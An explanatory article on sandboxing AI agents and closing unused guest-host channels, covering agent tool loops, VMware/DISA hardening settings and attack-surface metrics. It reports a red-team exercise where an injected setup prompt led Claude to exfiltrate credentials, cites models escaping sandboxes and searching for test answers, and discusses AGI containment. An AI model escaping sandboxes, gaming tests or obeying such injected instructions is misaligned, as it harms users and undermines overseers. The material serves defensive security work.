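# Restricting tool and file-transfer channels between AI agents and their host machines

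## What connects an AI agent to the machine it runs on?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and continues. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent must search the mailbox, open several messages and write to a disk. A language model only produces text, so it cannot do any of these things itself. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, receives the model's requests, carries them out and returns the results.

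What an agent can do to a computer therefore depends on which shared folders, command lines, network services, passwords and keys its harness can reach. Administrators of virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones) have long closed such paths when nobody uses them, and much of that practice also applies to agents. Agents are harder to restrict because they need some of these paths open at some moments, for purposes that nobody can list in full beforehand.

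### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call is the model's structured request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces one through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. Besides the user's sentence, the prompt holds a list of the available tools and their arguments, a description of the sandbox rules, and the name of the current folder.
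2. The model emits a short structured record. It contains the name of a tool (the shell, which runs typed commands), a command that prints the README, and the folder in which to run it.
3. The harness parses the record and starts a process on the user's computer. That process opens the file and prints its contents.
4. The harness captures the printed text and appends it to the prompt, with an identifier that ties it to the request.
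5. The harness sends the lengthened prompt back to the model. The model can now emit a further call, for instance one that edits the file, and when the harness carries that out the file on the user's disk changes.
6. Once the model emits an ordinary message in place of a call, the loop stops and the user has control again.

A single request can go through this loop hundreds of times, and the model contributes only text each time. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) gives the same account of OpenAI's hosted service, where the model proposes shell commands and a separate container service executes them. If the harness offers no tool for sending email, and no shell from which another program could send it, nothing carries out the model's request to send an email.

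"The machine it runs on" can mean up to three computers. The model usually runs in its provider's data centre, the harness may run on a laptop, and the process that carries out a command may run on either of those or somewhere else. Anthropic classifies tools by where they execute. A developer's own application executes most of them, and Anthropic's servers execute a few, such as web search. The machine that carries out the command matters most for security, along with everything that machine can reach.

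The output a tool returns matters as much as the calls an agent makes, because it enters the same prompt as the user's request. A web page or an email can therefore contain instructions that the model may follow as if the user had written them. This is called prompt injection. It is hard to stop with simple filtering because agents have good reason to follow some instructions they encounter midway through a task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which has to influence the agent's behaviour for the agent to learn how the tool works.

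### Hosts, guests and sandboxes

When the harness starts a process, that process normally has the same rights as the person who started the harness. A sandbox is any enforced boundary around running code that narrows those rights. Inspect, the open-source framework the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test AI models, has a "local" option that runs commands as the current user with no sandbox, according to AISI's guide *Sandboxing*.

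Some sandboxes are sets of operating-system rules that specify which files and other resources a process may use and block the rest. A container goes further by giving a group of processes their own view of files, network and other processes, but they still share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Virtualisation provides more separation. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a low-level software layer that lets several operating systems run at once on one host. The host is the machine that provides the hardware, the guest is the system running in a virtual machine on it, and the hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them separate from each other and from the host. A guest has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

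Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company has used all of these. Claude Code, which works on a developer's own machine, uses operating-system rules. Code that the claude.ai chatbot writes runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a virtual machine. The engineers based these choices partly on who would be supervising the agent, since a developer can usually judge a shell command before approving it and most office workers can't.

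A channel is any path by which data or commands can cross the boundary of a sandbox, in either direction. A sandbox with no channels would protect the host well but be useless, since neither the task nor the result could get through. The usual guide to how many channels to open is least privilege, which NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* defines as restricting users and processes to the minimum access their assigned tasks require. The email agent above needs to read messages and write one file, but not to send or delete mail. For virtual machines, the same principle leads to the advice in Route Fifty's *NIST's how-to on securing virtual machines* (2011) to disable unused virtual hardware.

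### The channels

Docker, known for its container software, also sells sandboxes for agents. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine, and Docker's documentation lists what crosses the boundary in each direction. The table's examples for mounts, network and credentials come from that documentation. Shared clipboards are a feature of desktop virtual machines. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, usually as an MCP server, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for such tools. A mount is a host folder made visible inside a sandbox with stated rights, such as read-only.

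| Channel | Direction of flow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command channel | Commands go in, output comes back | AISI's Inspect sends a container the command to list a folder and receives the listing |
| Mounts | Host files go in; with write access, changes come out | Docker's direct mode shares the project folder, and the agent's edits appear on the host at once |
| Clipboard | Both ways, where host and guest share one | A password that the user copies on the host becomes readable in the guest |
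| Devices | Depends on the device, often both ways | The host hands a USB stick or a graphics card to the guest |
| Network | Requests go out, replies come in | Docker's proxy on the host forwards connections to permitted destinations only |
| Credentials | A secret, or the use of it, goes in; authenticated requests go out | Docker's proxy adds a key to a request after the request has left the virtual machine |
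| Tool servers | Requests go out, results come in | An MCP server on the host queries a local database for the agent |

In the credentials row, the secret itself does not have to leave the host for the agent to use it. SSH, a common way of logging in to remote machines, can leave its private keys with a small helper program on the host. Docker can forward a connection to that helper into the virtual machine, where any process, including the agent, may then request signatures made with those keys. METR, which evaluates AI models, gives the agent less access. A trusted process outside the agent's environment makes every call to the model, so the credentials for those calls never enter that environment.

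Every effect an agent has passes through a channel that somebody opened, perhaps without noticing. Docker forwards the SSH connection whenever the host has a particular environment variable set. Inspect generates a container configuration with no network, but AISI warns that a user's custom configuration completely replaces this one, and Docker's default then gives the container outbound internet access. Flaws in the sandbox software can also open paths that nobody chose.

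Closing one channel may leave an equivalent one open elsewhere. In Inspect, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, outside the container, and only the work it explicitly sends through the sandbox interface (running a command, reading or writing a file) happens inside. An agent in a container without network access can therefore still search the web if it has a search tool. Codex has the same gap because its sandbox covers only its built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Local MCP servers used with Docker's sandboxes run on the host with the host's permissions. In all three systems, an operator who checks only the container's settings will misjudge what the agent can reach.

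AISI has a classification that helps here. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a post of August 2025, divides isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** isolation restricts which tools the model can call and whether it can execute code.
- **Host** isolation prevents the model from escaping into the host system or compromising it.
- **Network** isolation controls its dealings with external systems, including the internet.

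In AISI's scheme, the command channel and tool servers belong mostly to the tooling axis, while mounts, the clipboard and devices belong to the host axis. Credentials can involve both the host and network axes, because where a key is stored concerns the host and what it unlocks usually concerns the network. Separate axes let a tester set different restrictions on each. For example, a test of hacking skill might let the agent run commands freely inside a strongly isolated virtual machine with no internet access. AISI designed the scheme for evaluations, where the tester builds the environment from scratch, and it fits less well when the agent works among a person's own files and accounts.

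### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers sort the risks by where the harm starts.

A user may misuse the agent deliberately, to cause damage, or carelessly, by telling it to get round an annoying check or to run a destructive command they don't understand.

The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company doubts that better models will solve this problem. In its experience, weaker models make more obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

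An outside attacker may reach the agent through the files, tools or network services it uses. These attacks include prompt injection and conventional attacks on the harness and on the software that enforces the sandbox.

Real cases can involve more than one of these. In February 2026, in a controlled internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the colleague ran it in Claude Code. One step asked Claude to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher acted as an outside attacker, the colleague was a careless user, and the model did as it was told. The exercise tested only one prompt, so it does not establish how often such attacks succeed in general, but it shows why training the model to resist suspicious instructions has limited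 value when the instructions come from its own user. Either keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request would have stopped the theft, whoever was to blame.

Models may now resist most injected text, but some attacks still succeed. On a benchmark of such attacks, Anthropic reports a success rate against its Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker who can try once can often try again. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard which refuses correctly 99% of the time still leaves an opening in the remaining 1%. Closing a channel doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence, though this defence can still fail through a software flaw or a wrong setting.

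### An earlier statement of the problem

Researchers were studying these channels before language-model agents existed. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how to test an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with roughly human ability across most tasks, without knowing its motives or the extent of its skills. They imagined a system built to score highly at Super Mario Brothers. It exploits bugs in the game, then bugs in the software that runs the game, and ends up executing code on the server, without malice and only to score more points. Anthropic has given a similar account of models escaping a sandbox to finish a task.

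Their first requirement for a container (by which they meant any containment system) was that it prevent unintended input and output channels. Besides internet access, the obvious channel, they listed radio interference, deleted files still readable in a disk's free space, and information that survives from one test to the next. They argued that disconnecting the computer from every network would not be enough, because the system could still tamper with its logs or the hardware. So they also asked for trustworthy logs, reliable checks that can shut the system down, reproducible runs, a secure reset afterwards, and isolation between tests running at the same time.

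Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by the burden it places on the developer. Light containment is about as burdensome as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy containment severely hinders the work. Their follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), placed virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes in the light class and specialised hardware in the medium class. Heavy measures included limiting the system's output to a few yes/no answers in shuffled order.

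By that classification, almost all the agent sandboxes described above are light containment, which the 2017 paper describes as unlikely to suffice for a superintelligent system. A measure's grade does depend on the product, though. Running Cowork in a full virtual machine reduced its reliability enough that Anthropic later moved its loop outside and left only code execution inside. A heavy measure such as the yes/no limit would leave an agent with almost nothing to do, since its usefulness comes from the channels. Babcock and colleagues had already worried about containers that are "secure but unusable in practice", and still more about ones that work up to a point, after which a researcher disables something essential to get past a limitation.

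## Which links between guest and host do virtualisation guides switch off?

Virtual machine products come with links between guest and host, mainly for convenience. Someone working in a guest can paste text copied on the host, drag a file from one window to the other, or open a host folder as if it were a local disk.

The general advice to switch off unused links comes from NIST. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman, 2011) tells administrators to disable hypervisor services such as clipboard and file sharing unless somebody needs them, and to disconnect unused virtual hardware in every guest. It puts most emphasis on virtual CD and floppy drives, but also lists serial and parallel ports and any network adapter beyond the main one. It gives similar advice for physical hardware, such as unplugging a removable disk after a backup. A later NIST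 guide, *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), lists control over which virtual machines may use which devices as one of a hypervisor's five basic functions. It covers servers and excludes desktops, so the 2011 advice still matters for desktop machines, where most of the convenience links are.

The most detailed rules are for vSphere, VMware's server product, whose hypervisor is called ESXi. The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs). According to VMware's *Securing the Foundation*, a STIG lists the settings, values and verification steps required before the Defense Department accepts a product. Each rule has a severity of high, medium or low, and a machine that breaks it gets a "finding". Some banks, hospitals and other companies adopt STIGs voluntarily. DISA's *VMware vSphere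 8.0 Virtual Machine Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024) covers version 8. For version 9.1, VMware's owner Broadcom has published a "readiness guide" that DISA has not yet approved.

### Shared folders

VMware's shared folders use the Host Guest File System (HGFS). A folder on the host's disk appears in the guest, usually as a network drive. Programs in the guest can read the folder's contents and, if they have write access, leave files for someone on the host to open later. Scarfone and colleagues singled out folders shared by several guests, because malware in one guest can reach the others through them. They recommended that organisations apply their existing network storage policies to these folders.

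Oracle's *Security Guide* for VirtualBox, a desktop virtualisation product, warns that anyone who logs in to the guest over the network can also read the shared folder, because VirtualBox cannot block access for remote users only.

HGFS also lets the host move files into and out of the guest, through a server included in VMware Tools, the package of helper programs that runs inside the guest. According to VMware, when `isolation.tools.hgfsServerSet.disable` is TRUE, the host process running the virtual machine no longer receives VMware Tools' announcement of this server. A separate setting, `isolation.tools.hgfs.disable`, turns off the sharing of host folders with the guest.

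DISA used to require the first of these settings because an attacker could use the link to transfer files inside the guest, according to the vSphere 6.7 STIG text reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *VMCH-67-000007*. The rule therefore mainly protected the guest from someone who already had some access on the host side. In the version 6.5 STIG, as listed in cyber.trackr.live's *DoD Compliance · STIG*, the HGFS rule has medium severity, while the rules on copying and pasting have low severity. Someone running untrusted code in a guest is more concerned with protecting the host from the guest, and for them the ordinary shared folder matters more.

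DISA acknowledged that the HGFS rule would break programs that use HGFS to transfer files to and from the guest, including some commands in VIX, a VMware interface for scripting virtual machines. A company that copies installers or log files this way would have to find another method. But VMware says in its instructions for the setting that it affects only shared folders, not VIX file transfers or automatic Tools upgrades. These statements can't both be right about the same commands, so anyone still running an old version would be safer testing their scripts on one machine before applying the setting to the rest.

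The disagreement no longer matters on ESXi 8, because VMware lists `isolation.tools.hgfsServerSet.disable` among 21 settings that this version does not implement or expose. VMware states that the setting's presence or absence makes no difference to security, so adding it on ESXi 8 satisfies an old checklist without closing any channel. In an earlier post about VMware Tools 11.1.0, VMware had already written that "ESXi does not implement Shared Folders". The setting got into server guidance because the same virtual machine can also run on VMware's desktop products, Workstation and Fusion, and VMware advised administrators to disable features that vSphere did not use.

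### Clipboard, drag and drop

A shared clipboard is risky because it can expose data the user did not choose to share. On vSphere, an administrator usually works in a guest through a console window, which shows the guest's screen on the administrator's own computer. According to VMware, if clipboard sharing is on, ordinary users and processes in the guest can access that computer's clipboard whenever the console window has the focus. They can read whatever the administrator last copied, even if the administrator never pasted it. The exposed computer is the administrator's, which may be far from the server that hosts the guest.

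Clipboards can also connect guests to one another. Scarfone and colleagues describe systems in which text copied in one guest appears on the clipboards of the other guests on the same hypervisor. They considered shared disks and shared clipboards the most likely routes for an infection to spread between guests. If one guest is compromised while sharing is on, the administrator must either restore every guest on the machine from a clean copy or investigate each one. If sharing is off, the administrator has much less reason to suspect the other guests.

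Drag and drop carries whole files in both directions. It works from inside some applications, so a user can drag a document out of an archive program without extracting it first. VMware suggests turning these features off in its desktop software to prevent accidental transfers. In its rules for vSphere 8, DISA instead warns that copying, pasting or dragging between the guest and the remote console could let an attacker compromise the virtual machine.

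Setting `isolation.tools.copy.disable`, `isolation.tools.paste.disable` and `isolation.tools.dnd.disable` to TRUE turns off copy, paste and drag-and-drop between guest and host on vSphere. These settings are in the virtual machine's configuration, outside the guest. VMware notes that the copy and paste options override any choice made in the VMware Tools control panel inside the guest. A program that takes over the guest therefore can't restore clipboard sharing by changing a preference there.

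The settings cover VMware's own console and have no effect on a connection made by software inside the guest, such as Microsoft's Remote Desktop, which has its own clipboard sharing and a separate switch for it. An administrator who sets all three values may therefore still be sharing a clipboard when working in the guest through Remote Desktop.

VirtualBox can share the clipboard from host to guest, from guest to host, in both directions, or not at all. A user who only wants to copy error messages out of a guest can choose the guest-to-host mode, which prevents the guest from reading passwords copied on the host.

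### USB sticks, discs and other devices

A guest normally uses simulated devices, which the hypervisor keeps separate from the real hardware. Passing a device through removes much of that separation. Oracle warns that a guest with a passed-through USB disk can rewrite the disk's partition table and hardware data as well as its files, and that a guest with CD/DVD passthrough could overwrite the disc. VMware warns that direct access to PCI devices (cards plugged into the server's main board) on vSphere could give attackers privileged access to the hardware. Direct access also interferes with vSphere's features for moving running machines between hosts and restarting them after a failure.

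DISA requires administrators to remove floppy drives and serial, parallel and USB devices that a virtual machine does not need. It allows a CD drive to be connected temporarily, for instance while someone installs software. Like NIST's advice about the backup disk, this exception allows for links that are needed only briefly. Scarfone and colleagues note that hypervisors can change a guest's isolation while the guest runs, for example by switching its network on and off at specific times.

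Disconnecting a device helps only if the guest can't reconnect it. DISA's STIG for vSphere 8 describes how a user without administrator rights could, from inside the guest, reconnect a CD drive and read a disc left in it, or disconnect the network adapter. The setting `isolation.device.connectable.disable` prevents both. DISA describes the default as unsafe, but VMware lists the safe value as the default on version 8. DISA's description is probably left over from an older version, because its check passes a machine on which the setting is absent, which would make little sense if the default were unsafe.

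Removing virtual hardware can also cause problems. Without a virtual CD drive, an administrator may have trouble installing or maintaining VMware Tools. Removing the XHCI controller, which handles USB, can disable the console's keyboard and mouse in some guest operating systems. On Windows hosts, Oracle suggests leaving out USB support when installing VirtualBox if no guest will need it. USB support requires a driver in the host's kernel, so leaving it out also reduces the code that an attacker could try to exploit.

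### The console

Several people can share the console link to a virtual machine. VMware allows 40 simultaneous connections by default and advises a limit of 1. DISA requires that limit, as a medium-severity rule, because a user without administrator rights could connect during an administrator's session and watch. For Windows guests with VMware Tools, DISA also requires the guest to lock its screen when the last console user disconnects, because the next person to connect might otherwise find the session still logged in.

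VMware acknowledges that the one-connection limit has drawbacks. A session that has dropped but not closed can use up the only connection and lock everyone out, and VMware Cloud Director, also a VMware product, may need a higher limit. The limit also prevents support staff from sharing a console to debug a problem together, as some do.

### Programs in the guest that work for the host

VMware Tools gives the host side considerable power inside the guest. Its guest operations feature lets a vSphere administrator run a script in a guest without connecting to it over the network. The administrator needs a valid account on the guest, but if many guests accept the same company accounts, one stolen password may work on all of them. Other parts of Tools report running programs and their versions, install upgrades, or apply a "customisation" that can change administrator passwords and schedule commands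 for the next login. VMware also recommends turning off GlobalConf, which distributes Tools settings to guests centrally, unless an organisation needs it.

Most of the danger here runs from the host to the guest. An intruder who controls vSphere could run commands in the guests, and the version report would help them choose an attack for each one. Administrators can turn off guest operations, the version report and customisation in the Tools configuration inside the guest. VMware recommends setting such controls there because the intruder could re-enable them on the vSphere side. The clipboard settings sit outside the guest because they protect against an untrusted guest, so in both cases the controls belong on the side that the administrator trusts more.

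Turning these programs off can disable more than the clipboard. VMware's own monitoring product relies on several of them, and some organisations use them for patching and auditing. VMware therefore recommends talking to the vSphere administrators first, then trying the change on one machine, then five, then fifteen. An agent sandbox has the same problem, because its command channel is the same kind of link between guest and host.

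### Which links are on by default

vSphere disables copy-and-paste and drag-and-drop unless an administrator turns them on, while VMware's desktop software enables them unless the user turns them off. These defaults suit their users, since a person running a second operating system on a laptop expects to copy text between the two, whereas server administrators can usually manage without. Because an administrator can enable vSphere's console clipboard, Scarfone and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that hypervisors running directly on hardware, as server hypervisors typically do, offer no such sharing.

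Oracle's desktop product, VirtualBox, disables the shared clipboard on new virtual machines because a remote user of the guest could otherwise read or write the host's clipboard. But its default network mode, which gives the guest internet access through the host, also lets the guest reach the host's loopback interface. Programs on the host use that interface to communicate with each other, and many are written on the assumption that nothing outside the machine can connect. A guest with the clipboard and shared folders off could therefore still contact, say, an unprotected database on the host.

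Microsoft's products also vary in their defaults. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows, starts with clipboard sharing and networking on. The guest can't see host folders unless a configuration file maps them, but it can write to a mapped folder unless the file marks it read-only. Hyper-V, Microsoft's general hypervisor, has an "enhanced session" mode that can share the host's clipboard, local drives and some devices with the guest. That mode is on by default in desktop Windows and off in Windows Server. A separate service that lets the host copy files into a Hyper-V guest is off by default.

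On Linux, many administrators run guests with QEMU, a machine emulator, and manage them with libvirt. If the guest uses the SPICE remote display and has the SPICE agent installed, libvirt permits clipboard sharing and file transfer by default. Setting `copypaste='no'` turns off clipboard sharing, and a `filetransfer` element with `enable='no'` turns off file transfer. QEMU's guest agent lets the host run commands and read or write files in the guest. It works only if the administrator installs it in the guest and gives the virtual machine a channel for it, so leaving out the channel disables it.

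### Why write down a setting that is already safe?

In the STIG for vSphere 7, DISA (2024) acknowledges that copying is off by default but tells administrators to disable it explicitly so that audit controls can verify the setting. An auditor with hundreds of virtual machines relies on a program that reads each machine's configuration. The program can confirm the value if the file contains `isolation.tools.copy.disable = TRUE`, but if that line is missing, it needs the default for that version of vSphere to work out the setting.

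Guidance has since moved away from requiring an explicit setting. Tenable, a company that sells scanning software, publishes checks based on the benchmarks of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit whose advice many companies follow. For ESXi 7, Tenable's *8.4.21 (L1) Ensure VM Console Copy operations are disabled* calls for an explicit TRUE. For ESXi 8, its *7.18 (L1) Virtual machines must deactivate console copy operations* accepts TRUE or no value at all. DISA's rule for vSphere 8 repeats the old sentence about audit controls but no longer counts a missing setting as a finding. VMware's own vSphere 8 guide, as Tenable reproduces it, goes furthest and suggests a command that deletes the explicit setting.

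VMware fairly describes the disagreement over whether to set values explicitly when the defaults are already safe. Some administrators say they can only know and audit a value if they set it. Others say every setting needs "care and feeding" over the years, so it is simpler to leave a safe default alone. VMware takes the second view but leaves the choice to its customers. It has a commercial reason to dislike the old practice, since scanners that looked for obsolete settings led to support cases and to requests that VMware put those settings back in its guidance. But its review of 38 settings for version 8 supports its complaint. It found that 21 were unimplemented or unexposed, 15 already had the recommended value, and only two, the console limit and 3D graphics, needed changing.

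One good argument for the explicit line, largely separate from auditing, is that a virtual machine can be moved. It is a small set of files, one of which holds its settings. If someone moves a machine from vSphere to a laptop and opens it in VMware's desktop software, a missing copy setting leaves copying on, because that is the desktop default. An explicit TRUE would move with the machine and keep copying off. VMware's own advice is consistent with this, since it accepts a missing value only for machines that always run on vSphere. For a machine that will never leave the server, the explicit line adds little as long as the auditor's software knows the defaults.

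The written value can also differ from the setting in effect. DISA notes that a change to these settings takes effect only after the virtual machine has been powered off and started again, and that restarting the guest's operating system isn't enough. If an administrator turns the clipboard off from a command line while the machine is running, a scan before the next power-off would report that it is off when it is still on. To be sure, the administrator has to check when the machine was last powered off and started, or try to paste something.

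### The settings side by side

Neither DISA's rules nor VMware's suit every machine. VMware warns that the STIGs assume the most hostile environments, and that applying every rule without evaluating it first could break functions an organisation needs. It advises documenting any exception and testing changes outside production. The settings in the table below are VMware's unless a row names another product.

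| Link | Risk | Setting that closes it | Default | What breaks when it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared folders | The guest reads or changes host files; malware spreads between guests that share a folder | `isolation.tools.hgfs.disable` = TRUE | ESXi does not implement them | The guest loses direct access to host files |
| HGFS server registration | Someone on the host side moves files inside the guest | `isolation.tools.hgfsServerSet.disable` = TRUE | No effect on ESXi 8 | On version 6.7, some VIX file transfers according to DISA, none according to VMware |
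| Copy and paste | The guest reads the clipboard of the computer showing the console | `isolation.tools.copy.disable` and `isolation.tools.paste.disable` = TRUE | Off on vSphere and VirtualBox; on in VMware's desktop software | Users can't paste commands or text through the console |
| Drag and drop | Files cross by accident or in an attack | `isolation.tools.dnd.disable` = TRUE | Off on vSphere; on in VMware's desktop software | Users need another way to move files |
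| Reconnecting devices from inside the guest | An ordinary user reads a disc left in the drive or cuts off the network | `isolation.device.connectable.disable` = TRUE | Blocked on vSphere 8 | An administrator has to connect devices from outside |
| USB and disc devices | The guest can rewrite a passed-through disk or disc | Remove the device from the virtual machine | Depends on how someone built the machine | Possibly Tools installation (CD drive) or the console's keyboard and mouse (XHCI controller) |
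| Console sharing | Another user watches an administrator's session | `RemoteDisplay.maxConnections` = 1 | 40 connections | A dropped session can lock everyone out |
| Guest operations | An intruder who controls vSphere and has a guest account runs commands in the guest | `guestoperations disabled` = true, in the Tools configuration | On | Scripts and management products that run commands in guests |

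## Does switching off an unused channel make the host safer?

Hypervisors, like other large programs, contain flaws that nobody has found yet. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing (2008), in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications*, explain why developers can't remove them all. Specifications change, so correct code can become incorrect. Few companies write specifications precise enough to check a program against, and error-checking tools either miss errors or raise false alarms. The case for switching off an unused channel is that a flaw in the code behind it does no harm if attackers can't reach that code.

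The argument works only if the guest really loses access to the code when an administrator turns the link off. Sometimes it doesn't.

### Measuring what an attacker can reach

A system's attack surface is the part of it that an attacker can use to cause damage. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally, and Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, gave it a formal treatment. Their measure covers three kinds of resource:

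- **Methods** are the functions through which data enters or leaves the system, either directly or by way of another function.
- **Channels** are connections such as network sockets. This is narrower than the sense of "channel" used so far, which also includes shared files.
- **Untrusted data items** are files, database records and similar things that persist between runs and that both the system and the attacker can use.

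Simply counting these resources would be misleading, because an attacker gains more from a function that runs with full administrator rights than from one with few rights. Manadhata and Wing therefore weight each resource by its damage potential divided by the effort needed to use it. The analyst estimates damage potential from the privilege of a method, the protocol of a channel or the type of a data item, and effort from the access rights an attacker must acquire. For each of these attributes, the analyst ranks the possible values and gives them numbers.

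If $M$, $C$ and $I$ are the sets of methods, channels and untrusted data items, and $r$ is the ratio of damage potential to effort, the measure is a set of three sums:

$$\left( \sum_{m \in M} r(m),\; \sum_{c \in C} r(c),\; \sum_{d \in I} r(d) \right)$$

A hypothetical virtual machine on a laptop needs a virtual disk and a virtual network card. It also has a shared folder, a clipboard and a USB stick that nobody uses. The attacker controls a program inside the virtual machine, and the system to measure is the software on the host.

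Suppose host code scores 2 for damage if it runs with an ordinary user's rights and 4 if it runs in the kernel. A connection scores 1 if it carries only text and 2 if it carries files, packets or device commands. A data item scores 2 if someone on the host is likely to open it and 1 otherwise. Effort scores 1 if an ordinary user of the guest can do the action and 2 if it requires administrator rights there.

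| Link | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual disk (needed) | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Network card (needed) | 2/2 = 1 | 2/1 = 2 | 0 |
| Shared folder | 2/1 = 2 | 2/1 = 2 | 2/1 = 2 |
| Clipboard | 2/1 = 2 | 1/1 = 1 | 0 |
| USB stick | 4/2 = 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/1 = 2 |
| **Total with all five** | **8** | **7** | **5** |
| **Total with only the needed two** | **2** | **3** | **1** |

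The clipboard scores 0 for data items because its contents don't persist. Switching off the three unused links reduces the measure from (8, 7, 5) to (2, 3, 1). Other numbers would give different totals, but switching off the links would still lower them because every weight is positive.

Comparing one link with another is harder. Keeping the shared folder as well as the disk and network card gives (4, 5, 3). Keeping the USB stick instead of the shared folder gives (4, 4, 3), which is slightly better. But if the analyst rates kernel code at 8, the USB result becomes (6, 4, 3), which is worse than the shared folder's on methods and better on channels, and the measure provides no way to weigh one against the other. It is therefore stronger support for closing every unused link than for any ranking of those that remain.

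Manadhata and colleagues stress that a large attack surface doesn't imply many vulnerabilities, only that attackers can probably exploit the existing ones with less effort and more damage. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) adds that a smaller attack surface doesn't always improve security, since uninstalling security software also shrinks it. Turning off the VMware Tools functions that handle monitoring and patching could have the same drawback.

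The survey also discusses a variant that counts only the part of the attack surface that someone has used. According to the survey, this variant is better suited to studying past incidents than to predicting future ones. For example, it would not count a forgotten shared folder until an attacker used it.

Researchers have adapted the measure since. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* combines the damage-to-effort ratio with public records of known vulnerabilities to give a score between 0 and 1. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) applies a related formula to an AI agent system. It lists the system's exposed interfaces, including network ports and the places where the agent installs skills or runs tools. For each interface, it multiplies four factors:

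- the measured probability that an attack succeeds;
- the importance of the resources affected;
- the gain in privilege;
- the length of time for which an attacker could exploit the interface.

The time factor is useful for assessing agents because under this formula a link open for ten minutes contributes less than one left open all day. The probability is harder to measure because somebody has to attack the system, and the result holds only for attackers as skilled as those tested.

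### Flaws that switching off would have stopped

Manadhata and colleagues describe the real-world evidence that a smaller attack surface improves security as anecdotal. They cite the Sasser, Zotob and Nachi worms, which didn't harm some versions of Windows because Microsoft had reduced their attack surface. They also cite a flaw in Mozilla's code for SSL 2, an old encryption protocol. Firefox 1.5 and Firefox 2.0 both had the flaw, but attackers couldn't exploit it in Firefox 2.0 because Mozilla had reduced that version's attack surface. An administrator who switches off a shared folder hopes for a similar result, in which the flaw stays in the program but nobody can use it.

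Virtual machines have had similar cases. In 2008 VMware disclosed a flaw in the shared folders of its desktop products on Windows hosts (listed as CVE-2008-0923 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). If a user shared even one harmless folder, a program in the guest could read or change files anywhere on the host's disk. The attack required a shared folder, so switching the feature off prevented it.

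CVE-2016-7461, a drag-and-drop flaw in VMware Workstation and Fusion, could let a guest run code on the host. According to VMware's 2016 advisory, attackers could not exploit it on Workstation Pro or Fusion if the user had disabled both drag-and-drop and copy-and-paste. Turning off drag-and-drop alone was therefore not enough, even though the flaw was in that function. Users of Workstation Player, the simpler edition, did not have this workaround and had to install the update.

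In 2024, researchers reported several flaws in VMware's virtual USB controllers, including some that could let an attacker escape from the guest. VMware's workaround was to remove the controllers from the virtual machine. Administrators who had already followed the advice to remove unused USB hardware would have had less work to do in response.

These cases show that closing an unused channel can block real attacks, including ones nobody knew about when the administrator closed it, but they don't show how often this happens. Advisories describe individual flaws, and nobody seems to have compared break-ins on otherwise similar hosts with and without the unused channels.

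### Removing the devices altogether

Nguyen, Raj and colleagues (2010), most of them at Microsoft, took the idea further in *Improving the Security of Commodity Hypervisors for Cloud Computing* by building a hypervisor with as few virtual devices as possible. They started from the amount of code that has to work correctly for guests to stay isolated. Xen itself had only about 250,000 lines and Hyper-V just over 100,000, but each relied on a full operating system to manage devices for the guests. Linux had 11.2 million lines at the time, and Windows Server 2008 had 50 million.

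Nguyen and colleagues considered two other ways to deal with this code. One was a hypervisor of only 7,889 lines, but it could run just one virtual machine at a time, which made it useless to a cloud provider. The other was to divide the hypervisor into compartments, so that a break-in at one wouldn't spread to the rest. This didn't reduce the total amount of trusted code, and the researchers suspected that the connections between compartments increased it.

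They chose to leave the code in place and reduce the guest's access to it. Their design, then called Bunker-V, sorted virtual devices by whether a guest in the cloud needs them:

| Class | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous: cloud guests don't need them | Floppy drive, keyboard, mouse, monitor, serial port | Remove |
| Legacy: cloud guests don't need them, but the operating system won't start without them | Keyboard controller, an old timer chip, the ISA bus | Remove from the cloud server, but provide during startup |
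| Required | Storage, network card, PCI bus | Keep |

The legacy devices were the main difficulty, because ordinary versions of Windows and Linux look for them on startup. A method called delusional boot solved this. The provider starts the guest on a separate computer that has the legacy devices and is isolated from the rest of the data centre, then moves the guest to a cloud server without those devices.

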